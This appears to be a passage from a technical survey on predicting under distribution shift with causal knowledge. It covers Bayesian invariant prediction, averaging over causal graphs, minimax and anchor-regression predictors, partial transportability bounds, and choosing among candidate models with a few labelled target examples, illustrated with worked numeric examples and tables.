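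### Bayesian Invariant Prediction

An analyst with several training environments can leave out the graph and put the posterior directly on feature sets. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, call their version of this *Bayesian Invariant Prediction* (BIP). Their model generates the data as follows:

1. Draw a feature set S from a prior.
2. In each environment e, draw the features in S from a distribution specific to that environment.
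3. Draw Y given those features from a distribution g that is the same in every environment.
4. Draw the remaining features from another distribution specific to the environment.

The posterior probability of S is then proportional to

P(S) × ∏ g(y | features in S) / p_e(y | features in S),

where the product runs over all observations and p_e is the distribution of Y given these features in the observation's own environment. In practice, the analyst fits one regression to the pooled data for g and a separate regression in each environment for p_e. If S is invariant, the pooled regression fits almost as well as the separate ones. If it is not, the product shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests the same condition but returns only an intersection, while BIP keeps a probability for every set.

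Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true invariant set approaches 1 as the environments and the observations in each of them increase. The theorem requires that exactly one set is invariant, that the prior does not exclude it and that the regressions are consistent. The remaining probability on wrong sets shrinks at a rate of

R × exp(−κnEμ),

for n observations in each of E environments, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. R grows with the number of sets that the prior allows and with the prior weight on wrong sets. μ is the average divergence between the pooled and the separate distributions for the wrong set that is hardest to detect, so environments that differ more lead to faster learning.

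The requirement that exactly one set be invariant is demanding. In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 cause Y, and X3 and X4 are its effects. If X1, X2 and X3 vary between environments but the mechanism of X4 never does, both {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} are invariant. Wu and colleagues say that the posterior then spreads over several sets, but with estimated regressions it tends to favour the smaller set. This is because a separate regression fits its own environment at least as well as the pooled regression, and its advantage grows with the number of coefficients. For linear Gaussian regressions on k features in large samples, the logarithm of the estimated product averages −(E − 1)(k + 2)/2 for an invariant set. With ten environments, {X1, X2} would typically get about 90 times the weight of {X1, X2, X4}, even though {X1, X2, X4} has half the risk. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BIP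 ignores the uncertainty in its regressions and that this can distort the posterior in small samples.

The formula also contains no reward for predicting Y accurately. Take the earlier case of two large training environments that differ only in the mean of X1, where eight sets are invariant. If the logarithm of each product equals its average, the posterior gives 24% to {X1}, which had the highest risk of the eight, 9% to {X1, X2, X4} and 5% to the full set. The predictor averaged with these weights has the following risks in a target domain where X1 and X2 rise by t and X3 shifts by the same distance:

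| Predictor | Formula if X3 shifts up | Formula if X3 shifts down | Up, t = 3 | Down, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight sets | 0.57 + 0.03t² | 0.57 + 0.30t² | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| All four features | 0.33 + 0.11t² | 0.33 + 0.11t² | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The average beats the all-feature model in one direction because the errors from X2 and X3 partly cancel. In the other direction, these errors add up, and the average does much worse.

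For tables with many features, Wu and colleagues developed a variational version, BIP-VI, which fits a separate inclusion probability for each feature. This avoids enumerating every subset, but separate probabilities cannot express that exactly one of two features belongs in the set when it could be either. For example, a questionnaire and a blood test might both measure smoking, with the posterior putting 50% on using only the questionnaire and 50% on using only the blood test. Separate inclusion probabilities of 50% would instead put 25% on using both and 25% on using neither.

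In simulations with ten features and 20 environments, BIP, BIP-VI and ICP nearly always recovered the exact invariant set. BIP needed fewer environments to do so. With 450 features and up to 40 environments, only BIP-VI approached perfect recovery. The other methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they could handle only ten features and relied on the lasso to choose them. The true set had up to ten members, and if the lasso missed any of them, exact recovery was impossible.

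Wu and colleagues also used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with 262 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. They treated the two groups of samples as two environments and predicted which deletions would change the activity of a given gene. BIP-VI had the highest precision of the methods compared and made 371 correct predictions, against 67 for ICP after screening, but its recall was only moderate. These experiments measure how well BIP finds features and deletion effects, but none measures a predictor's error in a new domain.

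### Averaging causal effects and counterfactuals

Most recent work on averaging over causal structures estimates the effect of an action rather than predicting outcomes in a new domain. Kaptein's leading example is a job training program whose participants are more often employed. This could be because training helps people find work or because people with good prospects seek training. Expanding the program makes sense only in the first case.

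He simulated 6,400 datasets with 10 to 500 observations, choosing each causal direction half the time and using nonlinear relations or uneven noise to make the direction detectable. The loss was the squared distance from the ideal action plus a penalty for large actions. Averaging over the two directions reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with selecting the more probable one, and the advantage was largest in small samples. The simulation favours averaging somewhat, because the true graph is always one of the two candidates.

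*CAUSALGUARD* (2026) describes a method for calculating intervals for treatment effects. It gets a prior over graphs by asking a language model, for each pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. It then samples graphs from this prior, removes arrows that fail independence tests, and weights the resulting graphs by BIC and the prior. Each graph implies a set of variables to adjust for, and graphs that imply the same set share one estimate. The method averages these estimates and widens the resulting interval until it covers the required share of held-out cases, a technique called conformal calibration.

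On the IHDP benchmark, where the true effects are known, the intervals had an average width of 10.9, compared with about 18 for two conformal methods that ignore graph uncertainty. The narrower intervals still covered 99.9% of the true effects, against a target of 90%, so they were wider than necessary. On a dataset of protein measurements, they were wider than those of the other two methods (4.3 against about 2.5).

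The coverage guarantee holds even if every graph is wrong, but only because it is about the weighted average that the method constructs. Covering the true effect requires further assumptions, including that the weights concentrate on suitable adjustment sets. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases and new cases come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to a shifted domain.

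Han and colleagues average over graphs to predict counterfactuals. One of their tests has three Gaussian variables, T, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Six graphs, one for each ordering of the variables, fit this distribution equally well. For an individual with T = 1, the question is what Y would have been if T had been −1. Under three of the graphs, Y would have been the same; under two, it would have been lower by 1; and under one, lower by 2/3. If the graphs are weighted equally, the correct answer is a distribution over these three outcomes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

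The pretrained network, CAFE, approached this distribution as the dataset grew. The root-mean-square error of its posterior mean fell from 0.46 with 50 observations to 0.09 with 1,000. The spread between the three values correctly remained, because more observations cannot distinguish the graphs. The weights are equal because the developers chose to simulate all orderings equally often.

In the two-variable example, an averaged effect is also all that the analyst needs for prediction. Let b be the causal effect of Z on Y, which is r under graph A and 0 under graph B. A shift s in Z changes Y by bs, so the risk of cZ is

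(r − c)² + 1 − r² + (b − c)²t²,

and the coefficient that minimizes the expected risk is

c = (r + b̄t²)/(1 + t²),

where b̄ is the average of b over the graphs. With p = 0.7, b̄ is 0.56 and c is 0.608 as before. An analyst could therefore take b̄ from a method designed for causal effects. With many features and several shifted mechanisms, one effect is no longer enough, and researchers would have to test separately whether good estimates of effects lead to good predictions.

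### Wrong weights, missing graphs and large shifts

The benefit of averaging depends on how accurate the weights are. Suppose the analyst gives graph A weight p, but A is right in a share q of such problems. With r = 0.8 and t = 2, the expected risk exceeds the optimum by 2.05(p − q)². An analyst who uses p = 0.7 does better than one who commits to A unless A is right more than 85% of the time. But if the analyst uses p = 0.99 and the two graphs are equally common, the extra risk is 0.49, compared with 0.51 from committing to A, so overconfidence removes nearly all the benefit of averaging.

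Large samples can produce such overconfidence. The log-likelihood difference between two graphs usually grows in proportion to the number of observations, even if both graphs are wrong, so a slightly better approximation can end up with nearly all the weight. The prior matters more in small samples. CausalGuard reports that when the language model's prior was replaced with a uniform or an inverted one, interval widths varied by 38% of their mean on simulated data with 100 observations, but by at most 7% on real datasets with 50 or 200 observations.

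A graph that is missing from the list gets no weight. In the two-variable example, suppose Z lowers Y, with b = −0.5, but a hidden common cause makes the two positively correlated, so that r is still 0.8. The averaged coefficient of 0.608 then has a risk of 5.31, far above its risk under either graph on the list, while ignoring Z has a risk of 2. The analyst could not detect this problem from the training data on Z and Y, because their joint distribution can be the same as under A and B.

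Sampling can also miss the true graph by chance. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs. Even if the ordering is right and the prior gives the correct answer for each pair a probability of 0.9, a sampled graph is completely correct about twice in a billion draws. This matters less for prediction, because a wrong graph can still lead to the right feature set, and the list needs at least one graph that does.

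Even with correct weights, averaging can produce a large loss in a single deployment. At t = 10, the averaged coefficient is 0.56, and its risk is about 6 under graph A and 32 under graph B, whereas the predictor suited to each graph has a risk of at most 1 under that graph. Averaging makes sense if the analyst faces many similar problems and cares about the total loss, or can soon correct the weights with a few values of Y from the target domain. A hospital that will deploy one model and could not tolerate the result under graph B has more reason to choose the coefficient that minimizes the larger of the two risks.

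## Choosing a predictor for the worst case

A hospital that could not tolerate a large loss in its only deployment can choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, even if its average risk is higher. This *minimax* predictor solves

min over h of max over (G, s) of the risk of h under graph G and shift s,

where h ranges over the available predictors and (G, s) over the pairings of a graph with a shift that the analyst considers possible. These pairings form the *uncertainty set*. The analyst doesn't need to give them probabilities, as averaging over graphs would require. But every pairing is either in the set or out of it, and an unlikely one counts as much as a likely one.

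### Hedging between two graphs

In the two-variable example, Z causes Y in graph A and Y causes Z in graph B. A shift of +t or −t enters Z, and the predictor is cZ. Subtracting the two risk formulas gives

risk under A − risk under B = t²r(r − 2c).

Graph A is therefore the worse case when c is below r/2, and graph B when c is above it. Raising c towards r/2 reduces the risk under A. Above r/2 the risk under B is the larger one, and it has its minimum at c = r/(1 + t²). If t is at least 1, this minimum is at or below r/2, so going beyond r/2 only makes things worse. The minimax coefficient is then c = r/2, and the risk is the same under both graphs:

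1 − r² + r²(1 + t²)/4.

(For t below 1, the minimax coefficient is r/(1 + t²).) With r = 0.8 and t = 2, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | c | Risk under A | Risk under B | Expected risk if A has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| Average over graphs | 0.608 | 0.54 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Minimax | 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Ignore Z | 0 | 3.56 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

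The minimax coefficient reduces the largest risk from 1.88 to 1.16 and raises the expected risk by 0.22. Averaging would give the same coefficient if graph A had probability (t² − 1)/(2t²), which is 0.375 here. An analyst who believes that A has probability 0.7 but chooses the minimax coefficient is therefore acting as if that probability were 0.375.

The guarantee gets weaker as the shift grows. At t = 10, the minimax risk is 16.5 under both graphs, but an analyst who knew the graph could keep the risk at or below 1.

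### When more stable information does harm

With many features, one approach is to compare feature sets by their worst-case risk. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, divide the features into *mutable* ones, whose mechanisms can change in any way, and *stable* ones, whose mechanisms stay the same. The target's own mechanism also stays the same. For each subset S′ of the stable features, they consider the predictor

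E[Y | S′, do(mutable features)],

which belongs to the interventional level of the hierarchy of stable distributions described earlier, so it can still use the values of the mutable features. It might seem best to use all the stable features. For invariant feature sets, the larger set is indeed at least as good with enough data, but this doesn't carry over to interventional predictors.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease and two laboratories test for it. The first laboratory's test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The second laboratory's results are random. These error rates are the same everywhere, but hospitals differ in how they assign patients to laboratories, and the assignment can depend on whether the patient is sick. The laboratory is therefore the mutable variable, and the test result is stable.

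The predictor that uses the test result gives a patient a 50% probability of disease after a positive test at the first laboratory, 1.2% after a negative one, and 10% after any test at the second. If the hospital assigns patients at random, this predictor's squared-error risk is 0.055 at the first laboratory and 0.09 at the second. A predictor that ignores the tests and always gives 10% has risk 0.09. If another hospital sends every sick patient to the second laboratory and every healthy one to the first, the predictor that uses the result gives 10% to all the sick patients and 50% to a tenth of the healthy ones. Its risk is then 0.104, which is higher than the 0.09 from ignoring the tests.

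The graph here is disease → laboratory → result, with another arrow from disease to result. Liu and colleagues construct a counterexample on the same graph. They also prove that if Y has no arrow into any variable downstream of its mutable children, other than those children themselves, the full set of stable features has the lowest worst-case risk of all the subsets. Under this condition, the predictor is an ordinary conditional expectation given an invariant feature set, so the optimality argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies. The condition fails in the laboratory example because the result is downstream of the laboratory and has an arrow from the disease.

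*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) uses the same condition when people react to the predictor. For example, if an insurer charged more for red cars, drivers might buy cars of another colour without driving any more safely. In this setting, the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor, invariant or not, if the graphical condition holds and the possible shifts include ones strong enough to replace the shifted children of Y with pure noise.

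Where the condition fails, the stable blanket can be much too cautious. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin flip and X1 is a copy of it. The copy is perfect if X2 = 0 and wrong with probability p if X2 = 1, while X2 can depend on Y in any way. The graph has the same shape as in the laboratory example. The only invariant feature set is empty, and its predictor always outputs 1/2, which has risk 0.25. A classifier that uses both features has a risk of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 for p = 0.1, however X2 depends on Y. So a stable feature can be harmful or very useful under the same graph, depending on the probabilities.

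### Searching for the safest subset

When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each subset directly. They prove that the worst case always occurs when the mutable variables are a fixed function of their parents, such as a rule that sends the sick to the second laboratory. For each subset, they fit the predictor and then train a neural network to set the mutable variables to maximize the predictor's error. They choose the subset with the smallest maximum error. The estimate requires that there are no hidden causes and that every mechanism that can change later also changes between at least two training domains.

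Many subsets have the same worst-case risk, so the search doesn't need to visit them all. Two subsets are equivalent if they share a part that d-separates the rest of each from Y once the mutable variables are held fixed. For example, if X2 separates X1 from Y, then {X2} and {X1, X2} give the same predictor. Liu and colleagues prove that any graph in the right Markov equivalence class is enough to find the groups of equivalent subsets, so the directions of some arrows can be unknown. If few variables have more than two neighbours and the rest lie on a small number of chains, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of features.

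They tested the method on two simulations and on data from 757 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. In the latter, they predicted a score for difficulty with everyday activities from brain volumes, demographics and a genetic marker. Seven age groups served as domains, with four for training and three for testing. The learned graph had 25 stable variables and violated the graphical condition. Grouping the subsets reduced the search from about 33.6 million to 25,307, which took 42 hours instead of an estimated 6.4 years. The table shows the largest mean squared error in any test domain:

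| Method | Simulation, condition holds | Simulation, condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Most predictive invariant set | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Anchor regression | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Stable predictor with lowest validation error | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Stable predictor with lowest estimated worst-case risk | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

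The methods in the last two rows choose from the same predictors, so the difference between their results is due to the selection rule. In the simulation where the condition fails, the difference is only 0.02, and another method that learns invariant representations does just as well. The difference is larger on the Alzheimer's data, but those results come from three random splits, and some age groups had only 27 or 42 people. There is clearer evidence that subsets with lower validation error tended to have a higher maximum error in the test domains in both cases where the condition fails.

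### Shrinking a weight instead of dropping a feature

A subset method has to decide whether to use a feature, but the best answer may be to rely on it less. In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 cause Y, and X3 and X4 are its effects. Suppose the analyst knows the graph and knows that one of the two effects will shift by up to t in either direction, but not which one. Both effects are equally exposed, so the best linear predictor gives them the same weight w:

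(1 − 2w)(X1 + X2) + w(X3 + X4).

Its largest risk is

(1 − 2w)² + 2w² + w²t² = 1 − 4w + (6 + t²)w².

The three terms on the left come from the noise in Y, the noise in the two effects, and the shift. The minimum is at w = 2/(6 + t²), where the worst-case risk is 1 − 4/(6 + t²). The alternatives compare as follows:

| Predictor | Worst-case risk | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
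| Parents and one effect | 1/2 + t²/4 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| All features, trained on the source | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| All features, best weights | 1 − 4/(6 + t²) | 0.43 | 0.73 |

At t = 3, the parents are the best subset, but giving each effect a weight of 0.13 instead of the usual 0.33 reduces the worst-case risk by more than a quarter. Adding only one effect is the worst choice, because the predictor relies on it heavily and it may be the one that shifts. The best weights approach those of the all-feature model as t goes to zero and those of the parents-only model as t grows. Earlier optimality results for the parents and the stable blanket assume shifts can be arbitrarily strong, so they do not apply when t is bounded.

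### Anchor regression and DRIG

In practice the analyst rarely knows the graph or the size of the shift, so the weights have to come from data. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses differences between the training domains for this purpose. When the anchor is a domain label, the method minimizes

average squared residual around its domain's mean + γ × average squared domain mean.

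With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ penalizes predictors whose average error differs between domains.

The earlier linear example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows the effect of γ. A hidden variable affects both X and Y, and the training domains shift X by +1 or −1. Anchor regression gives X the coefficient (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. If X shifts by a fixed amount t in the target domain, the risks are:

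| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 4) | 1.33 | 3.89 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At t = 2, anchor regression with γ = t² = 4 does better than both least squares and the causal coefficient. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes the link between γ and the set of shifts as exact. Bühlmann explains that this set contains amplified versions of the shifts in the training data, and that γ determines how much larger they can be. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies this idea to patient data, where the unseen environment can be a database not used for training.

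Anchor regression only uses differences in means. Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), the method proposed in *Causality-oriented robustness*, also uses differences in variance. It minimizes

risk in the reference domain + γ × weighted average of (risk in each domain − risk in the reference domain),

where the reference domain is the one with the least noise. The result is least squares on the reference domain for γ = 0 and on the pooled data for γ = 1. As γ grows, it approaches the causal coefficients if the training shifts affect every feature but neither Y nor the hidden causes. The guarantee for a finite γ does not need this condition and can include shifts in Y.

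DRIG can find the best weights in the four-feature example without being given the graph. Suppose the training data consist of a reference domain, a domain with extra noise of variance 1 in X3, and a domain with extra noise of variance 1 in X4. If the three domains have equal weights and γ = 1.5t², DRIG returns exactly the minimax predictor for shifts of size t. For t = 3, this means γ = 13.5. Anchor regression would return pooled least squares for any γ, because the extra noise doesn't change any means.

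In an example from *Causality-oriented robustness*, the causal coefficient of a single feature is 2, and one of the two training domains adds a shift with a mean square of 1.25. Pooled least squares gives a coefficient of 2.31, which predicts better than the causal coefficient as long as the shift in the target domain has a mean square below 2.25. DRIG with γ = 5 gives 2.12, which predicts better than the causal coefficient up to 7.25, even though DRIG's uncertainty set only extends to 3.125. A moderate error in γ may therefore do little harm. Without data from the target domain, the analyst has to choose γ from knowledge of the application.

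### Shifts in directions that training never showed

Amplifying the training shifts does not protect against a different kind of shift, and can make the predictor more vulnerable to it. Suppose that only X3 varies between the training domains in the four-feature example. As γ grows, anchor regression and DRIG reduce the weight on X3 to zero and raise the weight on X4 from 1/3 to 1/2. If X4 then shifts by 3 in the target domain, the risk is 2.75, compared with 1.33 for ordinary least squares fitted to the source data.

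In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this problem for linear models with hidden confounding. The training data determine the causal coefficients only along directions in which the training domains shifted. In every other direction, many causal models fit equally well but imply different risks after a shift. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang therefore maximize the risk over both the models that fit the training data and the shifts allowed under each model. To keep this maximum finite, they assume an upper limit C on the overall size of the causal coefficients.

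In the two-variable example with a single training domain, the causal effect of Z on Y can be anything between −C and C. The largest possible risk of cZ is then

(r − c)² + 1 − r² + t²(C + |c|)².

The last term is large when the true effect has the opposite sign to c. For r = C = 0.8, the best coefficient is 0.48 at t = 0.5 and zero once t reaches 1. In their general theorem, the best predictor likewise uses some of the information in new directions when the shifts there are small, and none when they are large. Anchor regression has no such term, so its worst-case risk grows faster than necessary as the new shifts get larger. If all the shifts are in new directions, its risk grows at the same rate as the risk of least squares.

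They also tested their predictor on single-cell data for 28 genes, predicting each gene's activity from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been knocked out, and the test data included varying shares of cells with a different knockout. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test data contained only the knockout seen in training. As the share of cells with a new knockout increased, both methods fell further behind the predictor that allows for new directions. Each task had only three features. The analyst also still has to choose C and the size of the new shifts.

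### Bounding the risk over all compatible models

An analyst who already has a predictor may want to know how badly it could do. Jalaldoust and colleagues call a target risk *partially transportable* if the source data and a selection diagram imply an upper limit on it. The limit must hold for every structural causal model that reproduces the source data and agrees with the diagram. This requires no assumption about linearity or the size of the shift.

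In their example with ten binary causes of Y, the mechanisms of the causes and of the feature W can change, but the mechanism of the feature Z cannot. The earlier table gave the errors for one particular target domain, and the limits over all possible targets can be worked out directly:

- The classifier that uses the causes and W can be wrong in up to 100% of cases, because W could become the opposite of what it was in training.
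- The classifier that uses only the causes is wrong in 20% of cases in every target.
- The classifier that uses only Z is wrong in at most 10% of cases, because Z copies Y nine times out of ten whatever happens to W.

Z is an effect of Y, but it gives the best guarantee of the three.

For discrete variables, the analyst can calculate the limit by sorting individuals into types. Suppose X and Y are binary, X may affect Y, and they may share a hidden cause. Each individual has a value of X and one of four response types: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The probabilities of these eight combinations describe a domain completely. The source data restrict these probabilities, and if two domains share a mechanism, the corresponding probabilities must be equal in both. The analyst searches for the allowed target probabilities that give the largest risk.

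Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with two source domains. The target shares the mechanism of Y with the first source and the mechanism of X with the second. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in at most about a tenth of cases in each source, but its error in the target could be as high as 96%. In the first source, 72% of individuals have X = 1 and Y = 0, and the data cannot show whether their Y depends on X. If their Y is 0 regardless of X, the classifier will be wrong for each of them who has X = 0 in the target. In the target, 86% of all individuals have X = 0.

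The number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks as causal models and search for the largest risk with gradient methods. The networks share parameters for mechanisms that are the same in several domains. Jalaldoust and colleagues also propose Causal Robust Optimization, an iterative procedure to search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

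### The choice of uncertainty set

The minimax answer depends heavily on which cases the analyst includes. For the two-variable example with r = 0.8 and t = 2, five different uncertainty sets give these results:

| Possible cases | Minimax c | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Graph A, Z shifts | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Graph B, Z shifts | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Graph A or B, Z shifts | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Graph A or B, Z or Y shifts | 0.80 | 4.36 |
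| Any causal effect from −0.8 to 0.8, Z shifts | 0 | 3.56 |

The fourth row looks odd because adding more possible shifts brings the answer back to the all-feature model. If Z causes Y and Y's own mechanism shifts, the risk is at least 4.36 for any predictor. This risk is so high that the case determines the minimax choice, even though c hardly affects the risk there. The analyst therefore gives up protection in cases where c matters a lot.

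One remedy is to minimize the largest excess risk instead. A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus that of the best linear predictor for the same case. For the four cases in that row, this gives c = 0.60, with an excess risk of at most 0.97, while the all-feature coefficient of 0.8 can have an excess risk of 2.05. An analyst who is sure that only Z shifts would get c = 0.48 with this method and 0.40 with minimax risk.

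Other methods define the set without a graph. Distributionally robust optimization often includes every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. *Causality-oriented robustness* points out that if the real target is far away in one direction, the distance has to be large, so the set also includes many distributions that will never occur. Group distributionally robust optimization minimizes the largest risk over the training domains. This avoids implausible targets but does not protect against shifts larger than those in training.

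A wrong graph can also lead to an unsuitable set. Kühne and colleagues tested this with a light tunnel, a physical device in which sensors measure a colored light source. They predicted a binary variable derived from one sensor's reading, while an opponent chose among up to 49 settings that altered another pair of sensors. According to an incomplete published graph, the stable blanket contained only the color setting. Independence tests contradicted this graph, probably because background light affects all the sensors. A version of stabilized regression for classification, which used three training domains and no graph, also selected two unaltered sensors. It had the lowest error of the methods compared once the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the settings. The all-feature model did worst when the opponent could choose from many settings.

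Minimax is too cautious when large shifts are possible but rare. In the four-feature example, the minimax weights for t = 3 give a risk of 0.57 if nothing shifts, compared with 0.33 for the all-feature model. If one of the effects shifts by s, the all-feature model still has the lower risk when s is below about 1.6. If some deployments have a shift of 3 and the rest have none, the minimax weights have the lower average risk only when more than 29% of deployments have the shift.

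## Using a few labelled target examples to choose among candidates

A predictor chosen for the worst case protects against many possible target domains, but a hospital deploys it in only one. If the hospital can establish the true diagnosis for even a few of its patients, it can look for the predictor with the lowest risk among its own patients, without guarding against shifts that did not happen.

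A few labels can be very informative. In the two-variable example with r = 0.8 and t = 2, no amount of feature data from the target domain shows whether Z causes Y (graph A) or Y causes Z (graph B). But the errors of the predictor 0.8Z are centred on zero under graph A and on +1.6 or −1.6 under graph B, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each case. Choosing B if the error for one labelled case exceeds 0.8 in size, and A otherwise, is correct 82% of the time if A is true and 91% if B is true. With four labelled cases, using the average absolute error is correct about 98% of the time.

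This gain applies only to the domain that supplied the labels. In the four-feature example, X1 and X2 cause Y, X3 and X4 are its effects, and the equations for X1, X2 and X3 shift by t. If t is 0.5 when the hospital collects its labels, the all-feature model is the right choice. Its risk is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the model that uses X1, X2 and X4. If t later grows to 3, the all-feature model's risk rises to 1.33, while the other model's stays at 0.50.

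### Retraining and negative transfer

The simplest way to use the labels is to train a new model on them and ignore the source data. For linear regression with d features and n labels, the excess risk of this target-only model is of order d/n. In the four-feature example with Gaussian noise, a regression with an intercept has an expected excess risk of 0.79 with 8 labels, 0.16 with 16 and 0.04 with 50. The source model with X1, X2 and X4 has an excess risk of 0.17 without any target labels, so the target-only model becomes better at about 16 labels.

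*Negative transfer* occurs when using source data leads to a higher risk than training on the target labels alone. At t = 3, the all-feature source model has an excess risk of 1, so an analyst with 16 target labels would do much worse by continuing to use it than by training on those labels alone.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* compares such options on 400,000 patients from nine databases and describes three regimes. With very few target patients, it was best to use a model from the other databases unchanged, without using the target patients even to choose between models. With more patients, it was best to refit that model, and with a large number it was best to ignore the other databases. Refitting a linear model means minimizing the squared error on the target patients plus a penalty on the distance from the old coefficients, while refitting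 boosted trees means keeping the splits and updating the leaf values.

The most dissimilar database came from a Chinese children's hospital, where a new model needed data from fewer than 100 patients to match the imported one at predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Patients across the databases averaged about 25 observations each, so 100 patients can supply far more than 100 labels.

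### The two-step algorithm

Kostin and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses target labels to choose among the members of a candidate collection while guarding against negative transfer. It measures the distance between two models as the mean squared difference between their predictions for the target cases. The analyst first trains one linear model per candidate feature set on the source data and splits the target labels into two halves. The algorithm then works as follows:

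1. **Compare with a target-only model.** Fit a regression to the first half of the labels. Discard every candidate whose distance from this regression is more than a constant times (d + log(1/α))/n, where α is the accepted probability of failure. If no candidate remains, return the target-only regression.
2. **Aggregate and reject.** Use the second half to combine the remaining K candidates into one weighted predictor. Discard every candidate whose distance from this aggregate is more than a constant times (log K + log(1/α))/n. Repeat with the candidates that remain.

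Step 2 ends when a round discards nothing, and the algorithm returns the aggregate. If a round would discard every remaining candidate, the algorithm returns the one closest to the aggregate.

Step 1 works because the target-only regression is within about d/n of the best linear rule for the target domain, so a candidate far from the regression must also be far from the best rule. The acceptance band is a version of a *weak confidence set*, which *Help Me Help You* (2024) constructs for classification. Step 2 can use a narrower band because the number of labels needed to combine K fixed models grows only with log K.

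One way to form the aggregate is with exponential weights, where each candidate's weight is proportional to

exp(−n × mean squared error on the labels / β).

With eight labels and β = 2, two candidates with mean squared errors of 0.5 and 1.3 would get weights of about 96% and 4%. These weights depend on how well each candidate predicts in the target domain, whereas Bayesian averaging weights each graph by its probability.

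### The upper bound

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of the result is at most the smaller of two quantities:

- C(d + log(1/α))/n, the rate of the target-only model
- ε + Δ + 3r, where ε is the excess risk of the best candidate, Δ is a margin term and r is a source-estimation term

The first quantity limits negative transfer, since the result can be at most a constant factor worse than the target-only rate. The second can be much smaller if a good candidate exists. The source-estimation term r is generally of order √(d/m) for m source observations. It also grows with the difference between the feature distributions in the two domains.

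A candidate's *margin* is its target risk minus that of the best candidate. The term Δ is the largest margin among the candidates that the algorithm might fail to reject. These are the candidates whose margins are at most a constant times

ε + (log K + log(1/α))/n + r.

If the source data are unlimited and ε is small enough, about (log K)/(smallest margin) labels are therefore enough to bring Δ to zero. For 1,024 candidates and a smallest margin of 0.5, this is about 14 labels, up to a constant. Retraining would need about d/ε labels to match the best candidate, and this number can be very large if that candidate is nearly perfect.

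Causal knowledge helps by keeping K small. If the candidates are all 2^d subsets, log K is 0.69d, so aggregation has the same rate as retraining unless step 1 discards most of the subsets.

If a wide gap separates a group of good candidates from the rest, the algorithm can do at least as well as the worst of the good group by rejecting the rest, without finding the single best candidate. Large shifts create such gaps. In linear models without hidden causes, for almost all coefficient values, a shift of size t increases the risk of every set that does not d-separate Y from S by an amount proportional to t².

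The margin term does not always go to zero with enough data, although Kostin and colleagues describe it that way. A candidate whose margin is below a constant times ε stays in the group however many labels there are, and their proof gives a constant of at least 23. In the four-feature example, the bound would not separate the all-feature model from the model with X1, X2 and X4 until t exceeds 6. The bound as a whole still goes to zero, because the target-only rate determines it once there are enough labels.

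### Why picking the lowest error can take more labels

An analyst could skip the algorithm and pick the candidate with the lowest mean squared error on the labels. Let e be the better candidate's error for a case, and let δ be the difference between the two candidates' predictions. Their squared errors then differ by

(e + δ)² − e² = δ² + 2eδ.

If the better candidate is the best linear rule, the margin is the average of δ², and 2eδ is noise that averages to zero. A small margin then means δ is small, so the noise is small too, and the number of labels needed to find the better candidate grows like 1/margin.

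If neither candidate is close to the best rule, their predictions can differ widely even when their risks are almost equal. The noise in the estimated risk difference then stays large as the margin shrinks, and the number of labels needed to choose between them grows like 1/margin². For a margin of 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 labels instead of 100. A general guarantee for simple selection has to cover this case, so it adds a term of order √(log K/n) to the best candidate's excess risk, where K is the number of candidates and n the number of labels. Even adding the target-only model to the list does not rule out negative transfer, because the selection can pick a worse candidate.

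Averaging predictions deals with the difficult case in which two candidates have the same target risk. In the four-feature example, the all-feature model and the model with X1, X2 and X4 both have a target risk of 0.50 when t is about 1.22. More labels cannot identify a better model of the two, but the average of their predictions has a risk of 0.42. Aggregation methods use such mixtures to replace √(log K/n) with (log K)/n.

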